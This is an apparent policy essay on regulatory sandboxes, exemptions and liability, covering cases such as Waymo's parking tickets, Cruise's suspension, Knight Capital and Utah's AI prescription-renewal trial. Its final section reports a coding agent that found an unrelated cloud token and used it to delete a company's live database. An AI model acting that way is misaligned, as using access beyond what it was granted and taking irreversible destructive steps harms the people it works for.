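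No other company obtained a letter under the Bureau's original policy. Upstart received a second letter in 2020, but in 2022 it asked the Bureau to end that letter so it could change its model without waiting for a review. The Bureau withdrew its policy on such letters later that year. Upstart kept lending, which suggests that by then it valued the letter less than the freedom to update its model.

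Britain's Digital Securities Sandbox, which is separate from the FCA's general one, does change the law for its participants. It opened in 2024 for firms that want to issue, trade and settle securities using new technology, and legislation lets the authorities modify or set aside requirements that assume older systems. According to Latham & Watkins' *FCA Regulatory Sandboxes*, HSBC became the first entrant approved for live depository services in July 2026, so the scheme has produced few results yet. It may eventually provide much better evidence on waivers than the general sandbox.

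### Hilary Allen's objection

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, examined fintech sandboxes in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) and has become one of their leading critics. She argues that a sandbox gives up some protection for consumers and the financial system to encourage innovation that may not be worth having. Countries that compete for fintech companies have a reason to give up too much protection. A small test may also miss the most serious risks, because some products endanger the financial system only when many people use them.

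The FCA replies that it does not lower its standards. It expects less paperwork from a firm with 50 customers than from one with 5,000, but both have to protect their customers. Defenders add that start-ups will launch new products anyway, and that regulators are better off seeing them early. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* largely supports this view of the British scheme, which it describes as an active intervention that brings new firms into the supervised market.

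This is a good answer to the charge that the British sandbox is deregulation in disguise, though it would not help Arizona much. It does not address the worry about scale or the risk that a regulator becomes too close to the firms it coaches. In the interviews, firms said they did much of the work of deciding what compliance would mean for their own products, while the FCA responded to their proposals. The firms have the technical knowledge to do this, but they also have an interest in a lenient interpretation.

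Some critics think sandboxes interfere with the market too much. Cornelli and colleagues cite Hester Peirce, a member of the American securities regulator, who worried that officials running a sandbox could become gatekeepers and slow innovation. Places are scarce. The FCA received 142 sandbox applications in the year to March 2026 and accepted 14, though some decisions may still have been pending (FCA, 2026).

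Firms outside the sandbox also learn little from the tests inside it, because participants do not have to explain publicly why a product failed. If the FCA published the conditions and results of each test, including the failures, rejected applicants would get some of the benefit, and outsiders could check how customers fared.

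## Which strategy gives a company more reason to be careful?

Under either strategy, a company's reason to be careful depends on how much it stands to lose by being careless. It usually has far more to lose from the withdrawal of a permission than from a fine. An exemption is normally a permission that officials can withdraw, while a law that reassigns a duty may or may not create one.

### A simple model

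Suppose a company that cares only about money is deciding how much to spend on avoiding violations. If it is careless, it may have to compensate people it harms, pay fines, or give up its permission to operate. Its total expected cost is:

cost of care + (chance of harm × compensation) + (violations × share detected × fine) + (chance of losing permission × value of permission)

A company can't pay more compensation than its assets are worth, so one with $2 million can't pay a $20 million claim. Extra care is worth paying for if it costs less than it saves on the other three terms combined.

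In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi company could prevent 1,000 minor traffic violations a year by spending $500,000 on better software. The fine is $115 and the police detect one violation in ten, so preventing them all would save the company only $11,500 in fines. If the violations rarely hurt anyone, it would also save little on compensation, so continuing to break the rule would be cheaper. To make prevention cheaper through fines alone, the legislature would have to set the fine above $5,000, or above $500 if the police caught every violation.

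Now suppose the company's permit is worth $50 million, and the new software would cut the risk of losing it by two percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 million, twice the price of the software. The result depends heavily on the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure. If the company thought the software would cut the risk by only half a point, the saving would be $250,000 and it would not buy the software. A regulator therefore has little effect on this company if it never seems likely to use its powers, even if they are strong.

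Exemption and reassignment change different terms.

| What the company may lose | Effect of an exemption | Effect of a reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | None, unless the exemption also limits claims | None, unless the law also changes civil liability |
| Fines | Removes them for the waived rule only | Adds them for the company |
| Permission to operate | Creates a permission that officials may be able to withdraw | None, unless the law adds a power to suspend |

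An exemption removes a possible loss that is often small, but it can add a large one, which is losing the exemption itself. The more a company needs its exemption, the more reason it has to be careful. Upstart had little to fear from losing its no-action letter, which it gave up by choice, whereas Zoox can't run its robotaxi service without its exemption.

A reassignment can work through fines, through permission, or through both. Britain's Act uses both, while California's noncompliance notices rely on the permit alone.

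### Waymo's parking tickets

Parking shows what fines alone can do, because the duty to pay them never depended on having a driver. California makes a vehicle's registered owner and its driver jointly liable for parking penalties. When Waymo removed the driver, the owner was still liable under existing law.

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF. Waymo was growing quickly, and a company with more cars will collect more tickets even if each car parks just as well as before, so the increase is not proof that the fines are useless.

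A larger fleet accounts for part of the increase. The 2024 tickets went to a San Francisco fleet of about 300 cars, according to heise online's *Waymo*. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the wider Bay Area by August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Mileage is a better measure than fleet size, since a busy car makes more stops than an idle one. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found that the company's mileage in California grew by about 15% a month on average between August 2023 and December 2025.

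InsideEVs reports that Waymo had driven 18.2 million miles in San Francisco without a human driver by the end of January 2025. The company's own figures put the Bay Area total at 53.5 million by the end of that year and 82.4 million by the end of June 2026. Dividing the tickets by the cars and the miles gives these rough rates:

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per car per year | Tickets per million miles |
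|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 2 | 30 to 65 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 5 | 115 |
| 2026, to 19 July | 4,131 | 6 | 130 |

The 2024 range is wide because it is unclear how many of the early San Francisco miles Waymo drove before 2024. Kusano (2023) gives a limit, since Waymo had driven only 7.14 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles combined by the end of October 2023. The later rates are probably too low for San Francisco because they divide the city's tickets by miles from the whole Bay Area.

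On these figures, tickets per mile rose two- to fourfold between 2024 and 2025 and have changed little since. Growth in miles driven therefore explains much of the increase in tickets, but not all of it. The fines have not brought the rate down, though it might have been higher without them. The city may also have started ticketing robotaxis more readily.

The most likely explanation is that the fines are too small to matter. They came to $957,008 between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, about 1.5 cents per mile driven. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher quoted in Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026), said "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo". Waymo says it pays its tickets like any other driver, is working with the city's transport agency and keeps trying to improve.

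Some of the tickets look avoidable. Three spots account for about 15% of them, including 577 at one address near Fisherman's Wharf. Waymo could presumably stop using those spots, but passengers would have to walk further, and a company may well decide that an occasional $115 ticket is cheaper.

The other two terms in the model add almost nothing here. A robotaxi blocking a bus stop delays everyone aboard the bus by a minute or two, and none of them will sue. The tickets also don't seem to threaten Waymo's permission to operate. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo charge fares in more of Northern and Southern California. The approval letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), does not mention parking tickets. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, as it said had happened during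 a power cut in San Francisco. The Commission's staff decided that this objection was outside their remit, which was to check Waymo's passenger safety plan.

San Francisco issues the tickets and the state issues the permits, and the state did not consider the fines in its permit decision. A permit condition that capped tickets per mile would link the two. Fines that rose with each repeat offence at the same address would also give a company more reason to be careful, without putting its whole business at risk over parking.

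### Cruise and its permit

Cruise's permit was worth far more than the fines. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

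Cruise met officials from the department the next day. The video the officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. They learned this from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video but had internet trouble. It also concluded that staff had failed to point out the dragging.

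On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but that would not delay the suspension. The suspension had "no set time", according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Within three days Cruise had grounded its driverless cars everywhere, Hull and Welch reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

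The fines came later and were small. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). It paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for how its car drove. Press reports put the settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million.

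Cruise never resumed carrying paying passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors cited the time and money needed to compete, so the suspension may not have been the only cause. Losing the permit still cost Cruise much more than the fines and the settlement combined.

Cruise held a permit rather than an exemption, but officials can likewise stop an exempt company's business by withdrawing its exemption. The case also shows a drawback that the simple model leaves out. The more a company could lose if the regulator learned of an incident, the more reason it has to hide the incident. In the invented example, a company that thought disclosure would give it an even chance of losing its $50 million permit could avoid an expected loss of $25 million by keeping quiet. A maximum fine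 of $112,500 for withholding information would do little to deter it.

A regulator that relies on the threat of suspension needs its own ways to find out what happened, and it needs to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. The DMV made concealment a separate ground for suspension, and under Britain's Act, managers involved in concealment can go to prison.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

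Financial regulators had to decide who was responsible for autonomous software some years before robotaxis carried passengers. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the market access rule. It makes a broker with direct access to an exchange responsible for controlling the risks of all orders sent through its connection, whether they are its own or a customer's, even when customers direct their own trading.

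The broker must have controls designed to block plainly mistaken orders, such as duplicates, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. It must keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, broke the rule at great cost to itself. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to old code called Power Peg in the software that sent Knight's orders to the market. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the old code still worked.

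In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled them. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 orders in 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

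Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its orders also affected other traders by helping to move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

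The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so a larger fine would probably not have made Knight more careful. Knight already had a much larger financial reason to prevent the error, because it was trading at its own expense, but it had not noticed the danger. Ten months earlier it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, and it had fixed that fault without looking for others like it. On the morning of the disaster, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

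A company can only weigh the risks it knows about, so a specific duty may do more than a financial incentive. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A duty to have controls also applies before anything goes wrong. Knight had been in breach since July 2011, more than a year before its loss, and in principle the SEC could have acted then.

But the SEC did not act until after the disaster, and Knight's internal compliance work had not found the breach either. Its compliance department had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, largely by listing them and confirming that they worked. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but the episode is still a warning about laws that rely on companies to vouch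 for their own compliance, as Texas's does for driverless cars.

### Synapse and the missing records

Knight at least controlled the software it was responsible for. When Synapse collapsed in 2024, the banks depended on another company for the information they needed to carry out their legal duties.

Synapse Financial Technologies connected consumer finance apps, such as the savings app Yotta, to banks. The banks held the customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each customer. Banking regulators supervised the banks and expected them to oversee contractors such as Synapse, which was not a bank.

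Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May a dispute over access to its systems led its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, to freeze accounts, and more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, to sort out the accounts. She reported that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. The banks and Synapse disagreed about where the money had gone. Deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall because no bank had failed.

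A bank with a strict enough duty might have insisted on having its own copy of the ledger, which is a good argument for placing duties on companies that can bargain for the information they need. But the penalty would have to be likely and large enough to justify the cost of getting a copy, and a small bank that depends on a partner for deposits may not want to demand one. In September 2024 the deposit insurer proposed a more direct solution, requiring banks with such accounts to have continuous access to the records and to check the balances every day.

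By the time the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau settled its case against Synapse in 2025, the company had no money left to collect, so the penalty was one dollar. That penalty allowed the Bureau to draw on a fund for victims that other companies' penalties had paid for.

### The conditions for each strategy

Reassigning a duty gives a company reason to be careful only if the company controls the conduct, can see it, and can pay. A company without control has nothing useful to spend money on. If the law fined the owners of private self-driving cars when the cars ran red lights, the owners would pay more but could not improve the software. A company that can't see the conduct, as the banks could not, doesn't know where to spend. And a company that can't pay has little to fear from a larger fine or claim.

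Those three conditions are not enough to make a company careful. Waymo meets all of them for parking, but its tickets are cheap. Knight met them for its trading software and still overlooked the fault.

An exemption, by contrast, gives a company reason to be careful only if officials can revoke it and seem willing to. Seeming willing gets harder as a service grows. A city may readily suspend 20 robotaxis, but the company knows that suspending 1,200 would strand passengers who depend on them. Threats of smaller sanctions, such as California's freeway ban on Waymo, are more believable.

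The threat of losing an exemption also makes a company careful only if officials learn about harm. A careless drone operator ran little risk of losing one of the FAA's early exemptions, because the agency could not check whether operators met the conditions. Zoox sends NHTSA monthly reports, which guard against this problem.

Finally, the company must still owe compensation to people its product injures. If an exemption removes the fine and the harm is too minor for a regulator to withdraw permission, an injured person's claim may be the company's only financial reason to prevent that harm. An exemption that also barred claims would remove that reason too. A lawmaker might accept this for a product much safer than what it replaces, but would then be relying entirely on the regulator to keep the company careful.

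### Companies that cannot pay

The possibility of paying compensation does little to deter a company with few assets. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People and companies are "judgment proof" when they are too poor to pay what a court orders. They take too little care and do too much of the risky activity, because their victims bear part of the loss.

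In another invented example, a start-up with $2 million in assets sells a product that has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000, but the start-up can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $20,000. A $100,000 precaution that removed the risk would prevent twice its cost in expected harm, but the start-up would not buy it because it would save only $20,000. Larger fines would not help, since they come out of the same $2 million. A rich company can put itself in the same position by running the risky business through a subsidiary with little money.

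The usual reply is compulsory insurance. If the start-up had to insure against the full $20 million, an insurer would charge at least $200,000 without the precaution and much less with it. The precaution would then pay for itself, and victims would receive their money. Most countries already require drivers to carry insurance, and California requires robotaxi companies to have it before they charge fares.

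In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) want developers or deployers to carry insurance for some uses of AI, with premiums that depend on safety standards and certification. They point out that people who misuse AI systems may be unable to pay for the harm they do and that, in an extreme case, a court could collect little of what a terrorist group owed. This raises the question of whether the company that supplied the system should also be liable.

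Insurance restores the incentive only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. If it charges both the same, the start-up saves nothing by taking the precaution and no longer has its own $2 million at stake. Motor insurers have decades of claims to study, but an insurer covering a new kind of software has few. It could inspect the company's testing and controls instead, though Knight's own compliance staff did that and missed the problem. Over time, crash and incident reports like those regulators already collect would help insurers set better prices.

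The largest risks may be too large for any insurer to cover. Weil and colleagues mention damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. For such risks, they propose wider use of punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. A company would pay them after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so it would have reason to guard against the catastrophe. A company with few assets could not pay punitive damages either, unless its insurance covered them, and some American states, including California and New York, do not allow such coverage.

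## What have waivers for AI systems achieved so far?

Waivers for AI systems have led to better contracts and a draft law, but they have produced little evidence on whether an AI system can safely do licensed work alone. The best-known trial is in Utah, where an AI tool renews prescriptions. Seven months into the partnership, a doctor was still approving every renewal.

### How Utah grants relief

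The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. Such an agreement lets a company use AI despite a state law or rule that might otherwise restrict it. The agency responsible for the rule must also sign.

Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, can apply for a regulatory relief agreement. The agreement can lift a rule entirely, lower the fines for breaking it, or allow a cure period, which is time to correct a violation before any penalty. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* gives 30 days as an example of a cure period. A company that gets lower fines or a cure period, rather than an exemption, still has to obey the rule.

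The applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that it can monitor and reduce the risks, and that the test is no larger or longer than those risks justify. It must also show potentially substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks. This standard is easier to meet than the one Zoox faced, which required equal overall safety.

Relief lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies.

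The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May, added the second extension and the "joint interpretation agreement", in which the office and the relevant agency clarify how an existing rule applies to a company's AI without waiving it. The British financial regulator's individual guidance does much the same for fintech firms, which seem to value guidance more than waivers.

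In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Zach Boyd, the office's director, says that some products lack a clear route to market because the law is ambiguous, and others because the law forbids them. Only the second group needs an exemption. But a joint interpretation of an ambiguous rule expires on the same timetable as a waiver, which is odd, since the meaning of a rule doesn't change after a year. When the interpretation expires, a company that relied on it could again be unsure what the law allows.

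### What Utah waived for Doctronic

Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with the state of Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title. The tool went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), so about two of the agreement's 12 months had passed before it had any patients.

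A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The software is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

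Healthesystems counts 192 drugs on the approved list, none of them controlled substances. The state excluded injectables and, in principle, drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The list still included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and blood thinners such as apixaban, so most but not all of the drugs on it are "low-risk".

Normally, a licensed professional must authorise a renewal. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's use of the tool, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules, including one about giving patients their medical records.

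The Division gave similar protection to doctors whose names appear on the renewals. It will not pursue them for unlicensed or unprofessional conduct if they only serve as the named prescriber, relying on the AI, and do not deal directly with the patient or another provider. A doctor who reviews a renewal does more than that and can probably still be disciplined.

Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws stay in force, as does federal law, which Utah cannot waive. Federal law generally requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed to write them, which may be why the agreement provides for a named prescriber. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The trial therefore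 depends partly on the agency not intervening, and the agency could change its position without Utah's consent.

### How doctors' review is meant to recede

The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

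In April 2026 the state said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, as well as meet the patient numbers, before it moves from one phase to the next. Fierce Healthcare later described the second phase as a check on only 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the agreement requires.

The trial has barely used the waiver in its first phase, because a licensed doctor authorises each prescription, as the licensing rule intends. It has therefore mostly tested an assistant that prepares decisions for doctors. The later phases will address the harder question of what happens when no doctor reviews the prescription first.

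### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said the state had told them about the agreement only after the system went live. They also said renewals are not routine paperwork, because each one is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a medicine that no longer helps.

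The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were checking every renewal. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

The reply answers the objection to phase one but not the objection to the trial's later phases. The American College of Physicians opposed letting AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become occasional.

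The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a more detailed case in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), which compared the tool with current practice. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill, often 30 days' worth, without the prescriber's approval. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Requiring Doctronic to see every patient's full medical record would hold it to a stricter standard than some of these services.

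That comparison is reasonable, but the memorandum also notes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them, and that full records matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have. As a compromise, the office decided that Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would record their reasons if they declined.

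The office also proposed removing flecainide and adding safeguards for other drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the tool would ask about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and refer the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The office proposed requiring recent blood tests for blood thinners and one diuretic, although the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine tests. Board members had publicly raised several of these concerns, which suggests that the state should have consulted them before the launch. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

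### The published results

Before the trial, Doctronic's treatment plans had matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases in a study of 500 urgent-care visits. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care differs from managing long-term medicines.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors had disagreed with the tool, the risk was rated from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

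Fuller results came in May and covered the first five months. The tool recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest, which a second doctor then examined. In total, one or other of the doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors thought the tool could safely have recommended renewal in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor.

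Applied to an invented batch of 1,000 requests, these rates would give:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Tool recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| Tool recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Tool recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| Tool passes the case on, doctor agrees | 193 |
| Tool passes the case on, doctor thinks it was too cautious | 87 |

The tool errs towards caution, which is right for a new medical product. But in the third phase, those 22 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and a review of 5–10% would catch one or two of them. That may be acceptable if the disagreements are as mild as the state's early ratings indicate. Doctors also disagree with each other, and according to *Healthcare AI*, slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, they agreed with the tool about as often as with each other.

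The figures have other limits. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked the approvals in the same way. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the tool had gathered. If the tool missed that a patient's kidneys were failing, a doctor reading its summary might have approved the renewal too. Agreement between doctors and software also does not show whether patients stayed healthier or took their medicines more reliably.

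There appear to be no published results from the second or third phase. The first year of the agreement ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but it is unclear whether the office granted one.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

If the tool wrongly renews a blood thinner and the patient suffers a serious bleed, the agreement preserves the patient's right to seek any available legal remedy from Doctronic. It also makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and requires the company to cover the state's losses from any claim. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance, according to Medical Economics (2026). The agreement requires adequate financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance. However, the state now asks applicants for their insurance policies.

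Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages for each claim at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. A court might not have enforced all of these terms, but an injured patient would have had to contest them. The office noticed the problem and, in the May memorandum, proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Its later slides for the medical board list changes to the terms to clarify liability.

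The next agreements dealt with this in advance. In October 2026 Utah signed the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Magic Health, which trades as Nolla Health. Nolla's user terms may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the state must see them before launch. Nolla's 12 months also start when the product becomes available, so it will not lose time as Doctronic did. The newer agreement's general clause on legal remedies is narrower, because it refers to people who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's covers anyone harmed.

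Utah's waiver also reassigned some duties to Doctronic, which must follow most of the rules for telehealth providers and is the obvious defendant if something goes wrong. But it owes those duties under a temporary contract, and the main sanction is losing the waiver. Professional discipline normally gives prescribers a personal reason to be careful. That would largely disappear in the third phase, because the tool has no licence to lose and the Division has promised not to pursue the doctor whose name is on the prescription.

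The state may soon put the company's responsibility into law. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes draft language that the office published on 24 November 2026 for the legislature's 2027 session. The draft divides medical AI into systems that advise a clinician, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The company would be responsible as a healthcare provider and would have no protection from malpractice claims. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office has asked for comments.

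Utah has expanded the programme without waiting for the law. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports three more trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state has also signed agreements with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

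### Designs elsewhere

Texas opened its AI sandbox to applicants under a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. An approved company can test a system for up to 36 months without a licence or other state authorisation it would otherwise need, and can request an extension for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish it for breaking a waived rule. The state cannot waive the statute's bans on certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm. The law firm Hooper Lundy counts Texas among the states with active sandboxes, but the state does not appear to have published any results.

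Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would do something similar with federal rules. A company would apply to the White House science office, which would pass the request to the agencies responsible. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the science office. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber of Congress.

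The European Union's AI Act takes a more limited approach, waiving some fines but no requirements. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others, where companies develop and test systems under supervision before putting them on the market. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaching the Act or other laws whose regulators took part in the supervision. The company remains liable for damage to third parties. It leaves with a report it can use as evidence of compliance. This year's amendment to the Act moved the deadline for opening the sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

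Britain's AI Growth Lab is still a proposal. In October 2025 the government asked for evidence on a scheme that would temporarily switch off or modify some rules for supervised trials in areas such as healthcare and transport. It ruled out relaxing certain protections, including consumer protection, fundamental rights and workers' rights. It also suggested powers to make successful changes permanent without a full new Act of Parliament.

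| Scheme | What it can relax | For how long | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State rules, fines and time to correct violations | 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions | The company, under ordinary liability law |
| Texas | State licensing and other rules, except the AI statute's bans | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | The company, since only state enforcement stops |
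| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Federal agency rules | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten | The company, under state injury law |
| EU, Article 57 | Fines, but not the rules themselves | A limited period set in each sandbox plan | The company, under EU and national liability law |
| AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Selected British rules, outside the protected areas | A limited period, not yet fixed | Not settled |

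The European scheme would not have helped Doctronic much. Doctronic's problem was a rule that reserved prescribing for licensed people, and relief from AI Act fines does not remove a national licensing rule. The scheme suits a company that can comply but isn't sure how, so it is closer to Utah's joint interpretation agreement than to Utah's waivers.

### Should officials decide company by company?

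A waiver for one company can be far more specific than a statute. The state found the problems involving flecainide and Doctronic's terms of service because it was examining a particular product, and it could ask for changes within months. No legislature would have put a rule about flecainide in an AI law, and few legislators would have read the company's terms of service.

Waivers could lead to favouritism. Doctronic took its own proposal to the state and got permission to do something its competitors could not lawfully do. The state says it has no interest in any company's success, and it forbids participants to imply that they have its endorsement. It also publishes the agreements, which gives competitors a model to copy. But a full application runs from 20 to more than 50 pages and requires a working demonstration, which favours companies with money and lawyers. The SANDBOX Act would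 carry a larger risk, because a White House office could overrule the agencies that know the rules best.

Scaling is a more practical problem. Utah had about 40 new healthcare proposals to consider when it prepared its slides for the medical board. If it approved them all, it would have to hold about 480 evaluation meetings a year, one a month for each product, in addition to handling the data reports and audits. The office could group similar products under standard conditions, but it would then be close to writing a general rule, with less public debate than a legislature would give it.

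A trial can also end with no general rule to replace it. American drone operators, for example, have relied on waivers for over a decade. Utah's three-year limit should prevent such long reliance on waivers, but if the legislature has not acted by then, a company with thousands of patients must either stop or press for a law on whatever evidence exists. Utah already has a draft bill after about a year of trials. The draft covers systems that prescribe without meaningful review, though the state has yet to publish any results from a phase in which Doctronic's tool acts before a doctor does.

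## Who could be made to answer for what an AI agent does?

When an AI system causes harm, courts have mostly held the business that deployed it responsible, though they have decided very few cases about agents. The developer's responsibility is less clear, and suing the agent would be pointless because it owns nothing.

Several companies may each supply part of an agent. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS had deployed the agent, but the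 agent was a Cursor product running on a model from Anthropic, and a fourth company provided the cloud service.

Any of the four might have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, Cursor could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, Anthropic could have trained the model to be more cautious, and the cloud provider could have required human confirmation. If a law made "the company behind the agent" responsible, it would be unclear which of the four that was.

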